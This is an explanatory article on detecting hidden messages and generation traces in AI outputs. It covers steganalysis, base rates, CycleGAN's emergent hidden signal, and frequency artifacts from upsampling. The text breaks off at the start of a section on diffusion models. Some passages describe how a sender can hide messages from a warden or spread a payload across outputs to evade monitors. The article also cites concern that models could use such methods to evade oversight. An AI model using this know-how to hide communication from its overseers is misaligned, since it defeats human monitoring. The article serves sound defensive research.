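# Signal-processing tests for hidden information in the outputs of AI models

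## What hidden information is and what a test of outputs can see

An AI model's output, whether image, text or audio, can contain information that a person does not notice but another program can recover. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one neural network to turn aerial photographs into maps and a second to turn the maps back into photographs. Where a map showed a roof as solid grey, the second network still redrew the pattern of black dots from the original photograph.

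Training rewarded those networks for recovering the photograph, and a faint signal in the map was one way to do it, though nobody had asked them to hide anything. In a newer study, researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, for an ordinary-looking picture with a secret message in it and let the model choose the method (Dellinger, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*). For the sentence "THE MONSTER ACTS ON THE MOONSHINE MODULE", it drew a mountain lake at night and put the message in the stars. Each star's height in the sky indicates a letter (Loupia, 2026, *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*). GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, deciphered 44 of the 50 pictures with hidden messages, although the two models shared no key.

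The two cases call for different tests. The map contained the details of the photograph as pixel variations too weak to see, so a contrast boost helps. It would not help with the stars, which are already visible. A viewer misses their message only because nobody thinks of reading a star's height as a letter.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that large language models are beginning to show an ability to hide messages, and that a model with aims its developers did not intend could use this ability to evade oversight.

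### The prisoners' problem

Researchers usually describe the situation with a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. A warden reads every message between them and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a secret. A letter in cipher would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

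*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to work out whether the other's equipment could secretly send more information than the treaty allowed. Monitoring an AI model is a similar problem. The model is the sender, the receiver may be a person, another model or a later run of the same model, and the warden is whoever checks the outputs.

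Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, to conceal that the message exists. The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is measured in bits. "Cover" can mean either an ordinary output with no message in it or the output in which a sender hides one. Steganalysis is the practice of testing whether a given output carries a payload, and the party who does the testing is called the warden.

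A greyscale image commonly stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight binary digits. A sender can overwrite the last digit of every pixel with one bit of payload, changing no pixel's brightness by more than 1. An image of 512 by 512 pixels can hold 262,144 bits this way, or about 32 kilobytes, which is 12.5% of the image's size. The changes may be invisible to the eye, but Anderson and Petitcolas call this kind of hiding trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove. Longer payloads need more changes, which makes them easier to detect, so the safe capacity is far lower. Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, put it at no more than 1% of the cover's size, even for the best methods then available.

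Böhme also points out that a cover must contain something the warden cannot predict. The digits of π make a bad cover, however many are used, because the warden can recompute them and find the ones that are wrong. A photograph has unpredictable camera noise, and a language model can choose among several plausible next words. Most recent methods for text exploit that choice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payload steers the model's choice of words while it writes, so the sender no longer has to alter an existing text. Because there is no untouched original, the warden can only compare the text with ordinary outputs in general, using a statistical description of them called the reference distribution. The distance between that distribution and the distribution of message-carrying outputs, often measured as KL divergence,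 limits how well any test can do.

Encryption and watermarking are easy to confuse with steganography. Encryption hides what a message means but not that it exists, and its existence alone often reveals too much. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that enciphered its radio traffic and then found that criminals reacted to the mere presence of encrypted signals nearby. A sender can combine the two techniques by encrypting a payload and then hiding it. Watermarking puts a mark into a work to prove ownership or trace its origin, and everyone involved may know that the mark is there. A warden can defeat steganography just by detecting it, whereas an attacker has to remove a watermark or make it useless as proof.

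### Origin, presence and content

A test of an output may address any of three questions: whether a machine made it, whether it carries a hidden message, and what that message is. Evidence on one question often doesn't answer the others. A detector that recognises pictures from a certain generator will flag all of that generator's pictures, even if almost none of them carry a hidden message. If a person hides a message in a holiday photograph, even a perfect detector of machine-made images will not flag it. A steganalyst may also establish beyond reasonable doubt that a file carries a hidden message but be unable to read it because the sender encrypted it first.

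The questions of origin and presence concern different kinds of trace. A generation artifact is a regular trace that a model's method of generation leaves in its outputs, whatever their content. A message is information that the sender could have varied and that a reader with the right code can recover from the output. Watermarks on AI outputs don't fit neatly into either category, because developers add them deliberately but many convey only that a certain model produced the output.

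Investigators can look for hidden information in a model's outputs or inside the model itself. An output-side test examines what the model produced, such as pixels, sound samples, words, or the record of an agent's actions. Internal inspection examines the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). A common tool for this is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to read particular information from the activations. For the grey roof, an output-side test would examine the map's pixels, or feed the map to another program and examine the result. Internal inspection would look for numbers that represent the black dots inside the first network as it draws the roof. Anyone who has the map can attempt an output-side test, but internal inspection requires access to the network.

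### Signals and their frequencies

Many tests of model outputs treat each output as a signal, a list of numbers in a fixed order. For an image, the numbers may be the brightness of the pixels along a row, and for a recording, the air pressure at successive instants. For a text, they may be its log-probability sequence, the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). The Fourier transform rewrites the list as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, and the strengths of the waves make up the signal's spectrum.

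Take eight pixels that cross the edge between a dark area and a lighter one:

10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20

Now add a ripple that raises one pixel by 1, lowers the next by 1, and so on:

11, 9, 11, 9, 21, 19, 21, 19

On a scale that runs to 255, hardly anyone would see the difference between the two rows. Multiplying the values in a row by +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, adding the results and dividing by eight gives the amount of the fastest possible wave in that row. The plain row gives 10 − 10 + 10 − 10 + 20 − 20 + 20 − 20, which is 0. The rippled row gives 11 − 9 + 11 − 9 + 21 − 19 + 21 − 19, which is 8, and dividing by eight gives 1, the height of the ripple. The edge, where the values jump from 10 to 20, is ten times as large as the ripple but adds nothing to the sum.

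For slower waves the recipe is the same, except that the multipliers are the values of a cosine and a sine at the speed in question. (It takes both because a wave can start at any point in its cycle.) For a list of N numbers x(0), x(1), … x(N−1), the transform at frequency k is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), with the sum running over n from 0 to N−1.

The exponential is a compact way to write the cosine and the sine together, and k is the number of full cycles that the wave completes across the list. After rescaling to the height of each wave, the two rows look like this:

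| Cycles across the eight pixels | Plain row | Rippled row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 (the fastest possible) | 0 | 1 |

"High frequency" means quick change from one number to the next. In an image it is fine texture and sharp edges, where brightness changes within a pixel or two, and a full analysis measures it both horizontally and vertically. In a sound it is rapid vibration, which people hear as high pitch. In a sequence of numbers such as the log-probabilities of a text, neighbouring values keep jumping up and down, and frequency is naturally measured in cycles per token. A high-frequency signal need not be weak, although the one Chu and colleagues found in their maps was both.

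The plain row already has a fairly strong wave at three cycles, because slow waves alone cannot add up to a sharp edge. Strong high frequencies are therefore not evidence of hidden information until we know how strong they are in ordinary images. The ripple was easy to find because it happened to be at a frequency where the edge contributes nothing.

The spectrum also doesn't show why the ripple is there. A generator may leave it in every picture, which makes it an artifact and evidence of origin, or a sender may switch it on for "yes" and off for "no", which makes it a one-bit payload. The last line of the table looks the same in both cases. Longer payloads tend to be less conspicuous. Böhme models the payload as random bits because a sender can encrypt it before hiding it. Random variations spread their strength over all the frequencies, so they leave no single peak.

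### Error rates and rare messages

Most tests compute a score for each output and flag the output if its score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of outputs with a payload that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of outputs without a payload that it flags. Whoever runs the test can lower the threshold to catch more payloads, but this also increases the false positive rate.

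To summarise a test without choosing a threshold, researchers often report its AUC, short for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the detection rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that the test gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three outputs with payloads score 9, 6 and 4, and three innocent ones score 7, 3 and 2. In seven of the nine possible pairs the output with the payload scores higher, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (Some of the steganalysis literature, Böhme's book included, uses a rescaled version in which guessing counts as 0, and on that scale the same test would get about 0.56.)

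AUC can make a test look better than it is, because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all innocent outputs. The ROC curves of two tests can also cross, so the test with the higher AUC may be worse at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. One alternative on Böhme's list is the false positive rate at the threshold where the test detects half of the payloads.

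Low false positive rates matter because hidden messages are presumably rare. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 contains a hidden message, and a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million outputs, 100 contain a message, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 outputs without one. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged outputs, or about 1 in 112, contain a message.

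People tend not to believe this calculation when they first see it. Ignoring the rarity of what a test looks for is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. It assumes a system that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected that operators would learn to ignore the alarm if the ratio were much worse.

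Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the test in the example caught every message, only 1 flag in 101 would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would make nearly half of the flags correct, and cutting it to 1 in 100,000 would make nine in ten correct. Steinebach, Liu and Ester (2019), in *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels*, put the number of new images on social networks at up to 100 million a day. At that volume, a 1% false positive rate would produce about a million false accusations a day.

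The same test does much better in a laboratory. If half of the test set carries messages, 90 of every 91 flags are right, even though both error rates are unchanged. The position paper *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* makes the broader criticism that most published results, including its authors' own, apply "in laboratory conditions". Outside the laboratory, flags from tests of origin are more likely to be right than flags for hidden messages, because machine-made content is common. If one image in five comes from a generator, a test with these error rates is right in about 96 of every 100 flags.

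The lowest achievable false positive rate depends partly on the amount of evidence. Ker (2007) argued that a single cover holds too little evidence for rates near 1 in 100,000, unless the hiding method is so flawed that it leaves a signature, and proposed judging groups of objects together. This approach suits monitoring AI models fairly well, because a monitor can often collect thousands of outputs from the same model. However, a sender who expects this can spread a payload thinly across those outputs.

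## Amplifying a faint signal in an image: the CycleGAN case

CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues published in 2017, translates images from one style into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into maps. It is useful because it doesn't need matched pairs of images. A developer can train it on a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, even if no map shows the same streets as any photograph. Chu and colleagues used about 1,000 of each.

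### Why the training rewards a hidden signal

The two generators are F, which turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G, which turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images from generated ones, and training pushes F and G towards images that the discriminators accept. That alone would let F draw a convincing map of the wrong town. Training therefore also sends each image on a round trip through both generators and penalises any difference between what comes back and the original:

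‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

This is the cycle-consistency loss. The bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The loss was meant to make F draw a road wherever the photograph has one, because otherwise G could not restore the road.

Maps leave out details that photographs contain, such as the colour of roofs and the position of most trees, so many photographs fit the same map. Suppose two photographs differ only in one roof pixel, with a brightness of 200 in one and 100 in the other. If F produces the same map for both, G must produce the same output for both. An output of 150 for that pixel is off by 50 each time, and no other value has a lower average error. If F instead gives the roof a grey level of 180 in one map and 181 in the other, G can learn to turn 180 into 200 and 181 into 100, which reduces the error to zero.

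The discriminator is unlikely to prevent this. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that it is never given a real and a generated version of the same content, so it would have to detect a one-level difference without a reference. But it penalises flaws that make a map look wrong, which is presumably why the signal stays faint. If the model scoring the outputs does not penalise visible flaws, training can produce those instead. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes image generators whose plainly unrealistic artifacts receive high scores.

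*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, introduces the CycleGAN case as an example of collusion. The word fits in one respect, since both generators adapt to the signal. Chu and colleagues found that as training progressed, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a photograph the researchers had chosen. But the collusion requires no intention from either generator, because a single loss drives the training of both.

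### Enhancing the contrast

The first clue was the roof that looked plain grey in the map but regained its black dots in the rebuilt photograph, although the network had not seen the original photograph in training. Chu and colleagues found such mismatches with nearly every photograph they tried, and with CycleGANs they trained on other kinds of images.

When they zoomed in on parts of the map that looked solid, the pixel values turned out to vary. To make the variation visible they used adaptive histogram equalization, a standard technique that spreads the brightness values in each small area over the whole available range. Take a patch of grey roof, four pixels by four:

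180, 182, 180, 181  
181, 180, 182, 180  
180, 181, 180, 182  
182, 180, 181, 180

The program counts how many pixels have each value, then how many have that value or a lower one. It subtracts the count for the darkest value so that the scale starts at zero, then divides by the largest result and multiplies by 255.

| Old value | Pixels with this value | Pixels at or below it | After subtracting 8 | New value |
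|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 181 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 128 |
| 182 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 255 |

The patch that looked uniformly grey is now a pattern of black, mid-grey and white:

0, 255, 0, 128  
128, 0, 255, 0  
0, 128, 0, 255  
255, 0, 128, 0

"Adaptive" means the program does this separately for the neighbourhood of each pixel. Equalizing the whole image at once would achieve very little. In a 1,600-pixel image where only this patch contained these three values, 180 and 182 would end up about one level apart, because the other 1,584 pixels would take up almost all of the range.

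The new values depend on the order of the old ones and on how many pixels have each, but not on the size of the differences between them. A patch with the values 100, 150 and 200 in the same places would give the same result. An enhanced image therefore doesn't show how strong a signal is, and random noise of one level stands out as much as a message.

As a control, Chu and colleagues applied the same transformation to a real map from the training set. Compared with the real map, the generated map had an extra, fine-grained texture in regions that look empty. Without this comparison, a sceptic could have attributed the texture to the enhancement itself or to the way map images are normally stored.

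Enhancement shows that the generated map contains variation that real maps lack, but the comparison is only by eye, and the variation might be meaningless. F might put the same kind of texture into every map, whatever the photograph, as a generation artifact. The layers that enlarge an image inside a generator are known to leave regular patterns. One way to check would be to enhance maps from a network of the same design trained without the cycle-consistency loss.

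### Adding noise to the map

If the variation is a by-product, disturbing it should make little difference to G. Chu and colleagues therefore added noise to the maps before giving them to G, and measured how much the resulting photographs changed:

V = E ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

z is the noise, and the subscript 1 means that the formula adds up the absolute differences between pixels. E is the average, which they took over 50 aerial photographs. They varied the noise's typical size, ε, and its smoothness, σ. At low σ, each pixel gets its own random change. As σ increases, neighbouring pixels change in increasingly similar ways, as if the noise had been blurred.

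V was already close to its maximum when ε reached 3/256, or about three brightness levels. Nobody would notice noise this weak in the map, but it damaged the reconstructed photograph about as much as much stronger noise did. Saving the map as a lossy JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG saves space by discarding weak, rapid variation that people hardly see, and most of the information was apparently stored in that variation. A warden could therefore have closed this channel by re-saving every image as a lossy JPEG, even without knowing that the channel existed.

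With smooth noise, by contrast, V fell to its minimum once σ reached 2. Gradual changes in brightness therefore had little effect on G's output, even though the visible map consists mostly of such coarse features. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a weak, high-frequency signal.

The noise test shows that G depends on the fine variation, but not what G gets from it. A network that only exaggerated small differences in its input would also have a high V. Bashkirova and colleagues narrowed this down by comparing the two directions of translation between video game frames and label maps, in which each type of object has its own colour. CycleGAN has little need to hide information when it translates a label map to a frame and back, and its error there grew roughly in proportion to the noise. When it translated a frame to a label map and back,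 the error rose sharply and then levelled off once the noise reached about ten brightness levels.

They also ran a cleaner test. A label map should contain only the colours in its legend, so they replaced every pixel with the nearest legend colour and repeated the reconstruction. This removes any faint signal while leaving the visible map almost unchanged. It also makes the map more like the real label maps that the second generator saw in training, so an unusual input is unlikely to explain a bad reconstruction. The replacement raised the reconstruction error by 27.4 on their scale for an ordinary CycleGAN, compared with 9.2 for a version trained with noise added to its maps. The test only works when the legitimate colours are known, which rules out photographs and most medical images.

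Bashkirova and colleagues found the problem in all three translation methods they examined: CycleGAN, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle-consistency loss. To their surprise, CycleGAN was also sensitive to noise when it translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another performing the same actions. Neither set of images is more detailed than the other, so hiding information may not require a difference in detail. This evidence is weaker, however, because sensitivity to noise does not show what the signal contained.

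### Recovering the content

The reconstruction itself is the strongest evidence about the signal's content. G might have learned that white roofs often have dots, but guessing would not put the dots in the right places on a roof it had never seen. In an example from Bashkirova and colleagues that is even harder to explain as guesswork, CycleGAN wrongly labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the second generator turned the label map back into the original car.

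Chu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, ran the result through F, and subtracted the original map from the new one. The difference, Δ′, was whatever F had added to the map because of the tree. They did the same with a tree in another position to get a second difference, Δ″. When they added both to the original map, G drew a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws:

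G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ a photograph with two trees

When the experimenters varied the source image, the signal in the map varied with it, and the receiving network recovered the change. This shows that the signal carries information about the source and rules out a generation artifact that is the same in every map.

However, Δ′ extended far across the map, well beyond the area around the tree. When the researchers masked out the distant pixels, G still drew the tree, so the distant changes were not needed to recover it. Adding Δ′ to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, and sometimes produced artifacts. A warden therefore could not compile a list of pixel patterns that always mean "tree".

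The photograph that G recovers from a map shows what information the map holds for G, but it does not prove that F made the map from that photograph. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph and adjusted a map step by step until G turned it into that photograph. They could start from virtually any map, and the adjusted map looked the same as the original.

All of this required G, and the tree experiment also required running F on edited photographs. A warden may have only the image, but recent work on deliberate hiding suggests that hidden content can sometimes be identified without the network that hid it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, studied 11 networks built to hide one picture inside another. They trained one, HiNet, in the usual way and applied its decoder to images from the other ten. The decoded pictures were murky, so the researchers had a vision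 model use each one to search a large gallery for the hidden original. On one set of photographs, the right picture came first in 64.6% of searches for the most exposed network and 0.6% for the least exposed. Searching with the undecoded images failed.

Liu and colleagues think the decoder works on other networks partly because most of the networks hide information in middle and high frequencies. They did not try it on CycleGAN, and transplanting the tree signal from one map to another failed, which is some reason to expect CycleGAN's code to be less portable. Still, a borrowed decoder can sometimes show a warden what the hidden picture depicts, which enhancement and noise cannot do.

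### Camera noise, dithering and slow changes

Contrast enhancement works well on maps because their flat areas should contain no variation. A photograph of a grey wall contains random variation from the camera's sensor, which equalization turns into vivid grain. Someone who had only seen the CycleGAN images might mistake this grain for a hidden message. The right control is another photograph taken with the same camera and settings, which would show similar grain. Missing a real message is a more worrying error. If a sender hides a payload in the grain, both photographs look equally busy after enhancement, and comparing them by eye doesn't reveal it.

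Dithering is harder because the pattern is deliberate and does carry information. A file format that stores only whole brightness levels cannot represent a grey of 180.25, so a program may set one pixel in four to 181 and the rest to 180 to get the right average. Equalization turns this into white dots on black, which a real map without dithering would not have. The noise test could also give a false alarm, because a network that restores smooth shades from dithered images might well react strongly to small disturbances. The recovered content distinguishes the two cases, since that network recovers a shade of grey that a viewer could already see, while G recovered dots that no viewer could see in the CycleGAN map.

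A signal that varies slowly across the image would cause the opposite problem. Suppose a sender divides a map of 256 by 256 pixels into 64 blocks, each 32 pixels wide, and raises the brightness of a block by one level to encode a 1. If the equalization window is smaller than a block, brightness is constant within almost every window, so there is no contrast to stretch. At most, equalization reveals faint contours where blocks meet. Adding independent noise of three levels to each pixel would also do little to disrupt the signal, because a reader who knows the correct map colours can average the 1,024 pixels in a block, which reduces the error to 3/√1,024, or about 0.09 of a level.

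Smooth noise would be the better way to disrupt this signal, though it was harmless to CycleGAN's. The right disturbance depends on the code, so a reconstruction that survives one kind of noise is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Slow variation also limits how much the sender can hide. The blocks hold 64 bits, enough for an eight-character password, whereas one bit per pixel would give 65,536. This signal could not have carried the details that CycleGAN needed to rebuild a photograph.

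### Attempts to remove or use the signal

In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues used CycleGAN to turn drawings of ellipses into synthetic microscope images of cell nuclei, so that the drawings could serve as labels for training other software. In a severe case, the synthetic image showed only one nucleus, yet the second generator rebuilt the drawing almost perfectly, including the nuclei missing from the image. Software trained on such pairs would learn from labels for nuclei that are not in the image. The team also enhanced a generated and a real microscope image in the way Chu and colleagues had, and found information in seemingly empty regions of the generated one.

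To remove the hidden signal, they placed a filter between the two generators that cut the upper half of the frequencies before the second generator tried to rebuild the drawing. The rebuilt drawings then matched the visible nuclei, which is good evidence that the signal was gone. They also trained a program to find nuclei, using only synthetic images, and tested it on real ones. On the more varied of two datasets, the filter raised the program's F1 score (which combines missed nuclei and false detections, with 100 as perfect) from 68.6 to 74.0. Using a denoising network instead of the filter gave a slightly higher score of 74.7, although some invisible nuclei still reappeared in its reconstructions. Under a stricter standard for matching the outlines, the filter scored 67.4 and the denoising network 62.4. Adding random noise also removed the signal, but it made training unstable, and the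 average score fell to 50.3.

Another approach, which Chu and colleagues had suggested, is to give the map an extra image channel where F can put the surplus information instead of hiding it. Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) tried this in *DSA-CycleGAN* on microscope images of kidney tissue. Pathologists stain tissue in different ways to bring out different features, and the researchers wanted to translate between stains so that one program could find the kidney's filtering units in all of them. For two stains that resemble the target, the extra channel raised the average F1 score (1 is perfect) from 0.852 to 0.867. It lowered the score from 0.695 to 0.652 for two very different stains, probably because the channel also drew off biological features that belonged in the picture.

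Adding noise during training raised the score by 0.020 for the similar stains and 0.014 for the different ones. Nisar and colleagues suspect that very different stains need a stronger hidden signal that weak noise does not disrupt. Their own method penalises translated images whose statistics differ from those of real ones and did best on the difficult stains, with 0.730. These scores are only indirect evidence about hiding, since a translation can improve for other reasons.

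*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead made use of the effect to stop image translators from adding false features. If many of the maps in the training set have place names, for example, the network starts printing names on maps of places that have none. StegoGAN gave the generators an explicit channel for features with no counterpart in the other type of image, and added weak noise to the image so that the pixels could not also carry the same information. On brain scans of healthy people, CycleGAN produced spurious tumours in 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN.

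This design also produces a mask showing which parts of an image the network treats as having no counterpart. On maps with place names, the mask covered 81% of the lettering without anyone having labelled it. Only about a quarter of the area it marked was lettering, so the mask is a rough indication of what a CycleGAN would have had to hide. Producing it requires building and training a different network, so it can't be used to check an existing image.

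Training can also reward newer image translators for hiding information. *CycleDiff* (2025) applies a cycle-consistency loss to a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. This does not prove that the model hides anything, but the noise test would work on it without modification because the test only requires running the two translations.

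## Frequency patterns left by image generators

The faint texture in CycleGAN's maps carried information about the original photographs, but a similar texture can be just a by-product of how a network builds images. The best-understood by-products come from upsampling, the step in which a generator turns a small grid of numbers into a larger one.

### Why upsampling leaves a ripple

A generator typically starts from a small grid and doubles its width and height several times. One common method, transposed convolution, inserts a zero after every value and then runs a filter over the result to fill the gaps. Take four pixels from a flat area:

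1, 1, 1, 1

Inserting the zeros gives

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

A filter with the weights 0.45, 1 and 0.45 replaces each value with the value itself plus 0.45 times each of its two neighbours. (At the ends, the row wraps round.) An original pixel has a zero on both sides and stays at 1. A gap has a 1 on both sides and becomes 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9:

1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9

The flat area now has a ripple that repeats every two pixels. The Fourier transform shows how it got there:

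| Cycles across the eight pixels | After inserting zeros | The filter multiplies by | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean term) | 4 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 (the fastest possible) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Dividing these raw sums by eight gives an average brightness of 0.95 and a ripple of 0.05 above and below it. The zeros made the fastest wave as strong as the mean term. The filter removed most of that wave but left a peak of 0.4.

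Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved that inserting zeros copies the spectrum of any row. If the row has N values x(n) and the transform X(k), the new row has 2N values, and its transform X′ is

X′(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πik·2n/2N) = X(k)

X′(k + N) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N) · e^(−2πin) = X(k)

The inserted zeros add nothing to either sum, and the last factor in the second line is always 1 because n is a whole number. The upper half of the new spectrum is therefore an exact copy of the lower half.

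Weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would remove the ripple from a flat area, since each gap would become 1, but elsewhere they would remove only part of the copy. For example, the row 1, 0, −1, 0 (brightness relative to the average) is a single smooth wave. After the zeros are inserted and the filter is applied, it becomes 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, which has straight sides where the wave should curve. The new row has a strength of 3.41 at one cycle and 0.59 at three cycles, so the copy is about 17% as strong as the original.

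Nearest-neighbour upsampling, which repeats each pixel instead of inserting a zero, also keeps flat areas flat. But the same wave becomes blocky (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0), and the copy's amplitude is still about 41% of the wave's. A stronger filter would remove more of the copy, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also blur the image. Transposed convolution learns its weights in training, and they are not guaranteed to suppress high frequencies.

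Later doublings stretch the ripple. A pattern that repeats every two pixels repeats every four after the next doubling and every eight after the one after that. A generator that doubles three times can therefore leave ripples with periods of 8, 4 and 2 pixels. (Music generators that enlarge a signal in this way leave similar peaks in sound.)

### From an image to a verdict

Detectors look for these traces in up to four steps, although many skip one or two. The first step removes the scene by smoothing the image with a denoiser and subtracting the smooth version from the original. This leaves a noise residual that contains the sensor noise and any fine, regular pattern.

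The second step is a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which gives a strength for every combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. A ripple with a period of 8 pixels appears as isolated bright points at one eighth of a cycle per pixel and at multiples of that frequency. Some researchers instead use the closely related cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the strengths, because doubling the frequency in a natural image leaves about a quarter of the power.

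Radial averaging, the third step, reduces the two-dimensional spectrum to a curve by averaging the values in each ring of frequencies at the same distance from the centre. The curve shows clearly whether an image has too much or too little fine detail overall, but averaging nearly erases isolated peaks. In a 256 by 256 spectrum, the ring at radius 64 contains about 400 values, so a single peak 100 times as strong as its neighbours raises the ring's average by only about a quarter.

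Finally, a classifier learns from labelled examples to separate the spectra of real and generated images. It can be as simple as a weighted sum with a threshold.

### The GAN studies of 2019 to 2021

Most of the early work was on generative adversarial networks (GANs), such as CycleGAN. Zhang and colleagues trained two detectors, one on pixels and one on spectra, to tell photos of real horses from horse images made by CycleGAN, then tested both on 14 kinds of image. The pixel detector averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum detector 92.9%. On aerial photographs, the spectrum detector performed at chance, probably because small, regular buildings also have an unusual spectrum.

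The frequency pattern depended on the upsampling method. A detector trained only on images from CycleGANs with transposed convolution scored 54.0% on images from CycleGANs with nearest-neighbour upsampling. Training on both kinds raised the score to 96.5%.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, used radial averaging and a simple classifier. Trained on 80% of a sample of 1,000 high-resolution faces, the classifier labelled every test image correctly. It did worse on small face crops from manipulated videos, with an accuracy of 85% on single frames and 90% when its labels for a video's frames were combined by vote. They also found that transposed convolution added too much high-frequency content, while upsampling by interpolation left too little.

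In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tested a simple detector, a linear classifier, on real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN. It classified 75.8% of the 10,000 test images correctly from their pixels and all of them from their cosine transforms. They then trained three versions of StyleGAN, with increasingly smooth upsampling filters, on pictures of bedrooms. The linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 86.0% and then 84.2%, which supports the view that upsampling causes the trace, but a small neural network still identified every test image. A similar network identified pictures as real or as the output of one of four GANs with over 99% accuracy.

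These detectors were all trained on images from the generators they were tested on, or from closely related ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a detector on one GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on images from ten other generators. When they randomly blurred and compressed half of the training images, its average precision (a ranking score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 98.5 on StyleGAN and 96.8 on CycleGAN. It was only 66.3 on face swaps and 63.9 on a network that sharpens photographs, although a detector trained without blur or compression scored above 93 on both. All the generators used upsampling followed by filters, so a shared trace is plausible, but the detector worked on pixels and the experiment doesn't show what it learned.

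Upsampling is one proposed cause of the frequency discrepancy. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023) reviews other studies that attribute it to the filters' limited size, which makes high frequencies hard to learn. If that were the main cause, changing the upsampling method would make little difference.

In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) tested how upsampling affects the spectrum of generated images. They changed only the last upsampling step, since earlier layers work at lower resolutions and cannot directly produce the highest frequencies. The spectrum closely followed that of real images in 22 of 24 experiments with nearest-neighbour or bilinear upsampling (which fills each gap with an average of its neighbours), but never did so in the versions that inserted zeros. A published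 detector, trained on the original GANs, flagged between 68% and almost 100% of the faces from the versions with zeros and less than 0.5% of those from the other versions. Image quality was about the same across versions.

Switching to nearest-neighbour upsampling did not always work. With StarGAN, which edits faces, the detector still caught 52% of its images, and bilinear upsampling was needed instead. Durall and colleagues had proposed penalising generators for unrealistic spectra, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues noticed that the code for this remedy also switched to nearest-neighbour upsampling. In the same set-up, the switch was enough without the penalty.

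The detector that failed used only the highest quarter of the frequencies. A generator's earlier doublings of resolution leave lower-frequency ripples, which changing the last step does not necessarily remove. This is probably part of why Frank and colleagues could detect StyleGAN even though it does not insert zeros. The last step controls much of the trace at the highest frequencies, but removing that part of the trace doesn't make an image undetectable.

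### Diffusion models

Many current image generators are diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder handles the compression. Its encoder network shrinks an image, and its decoder network enlarges the result to full size, upsampling much as a GAN does.

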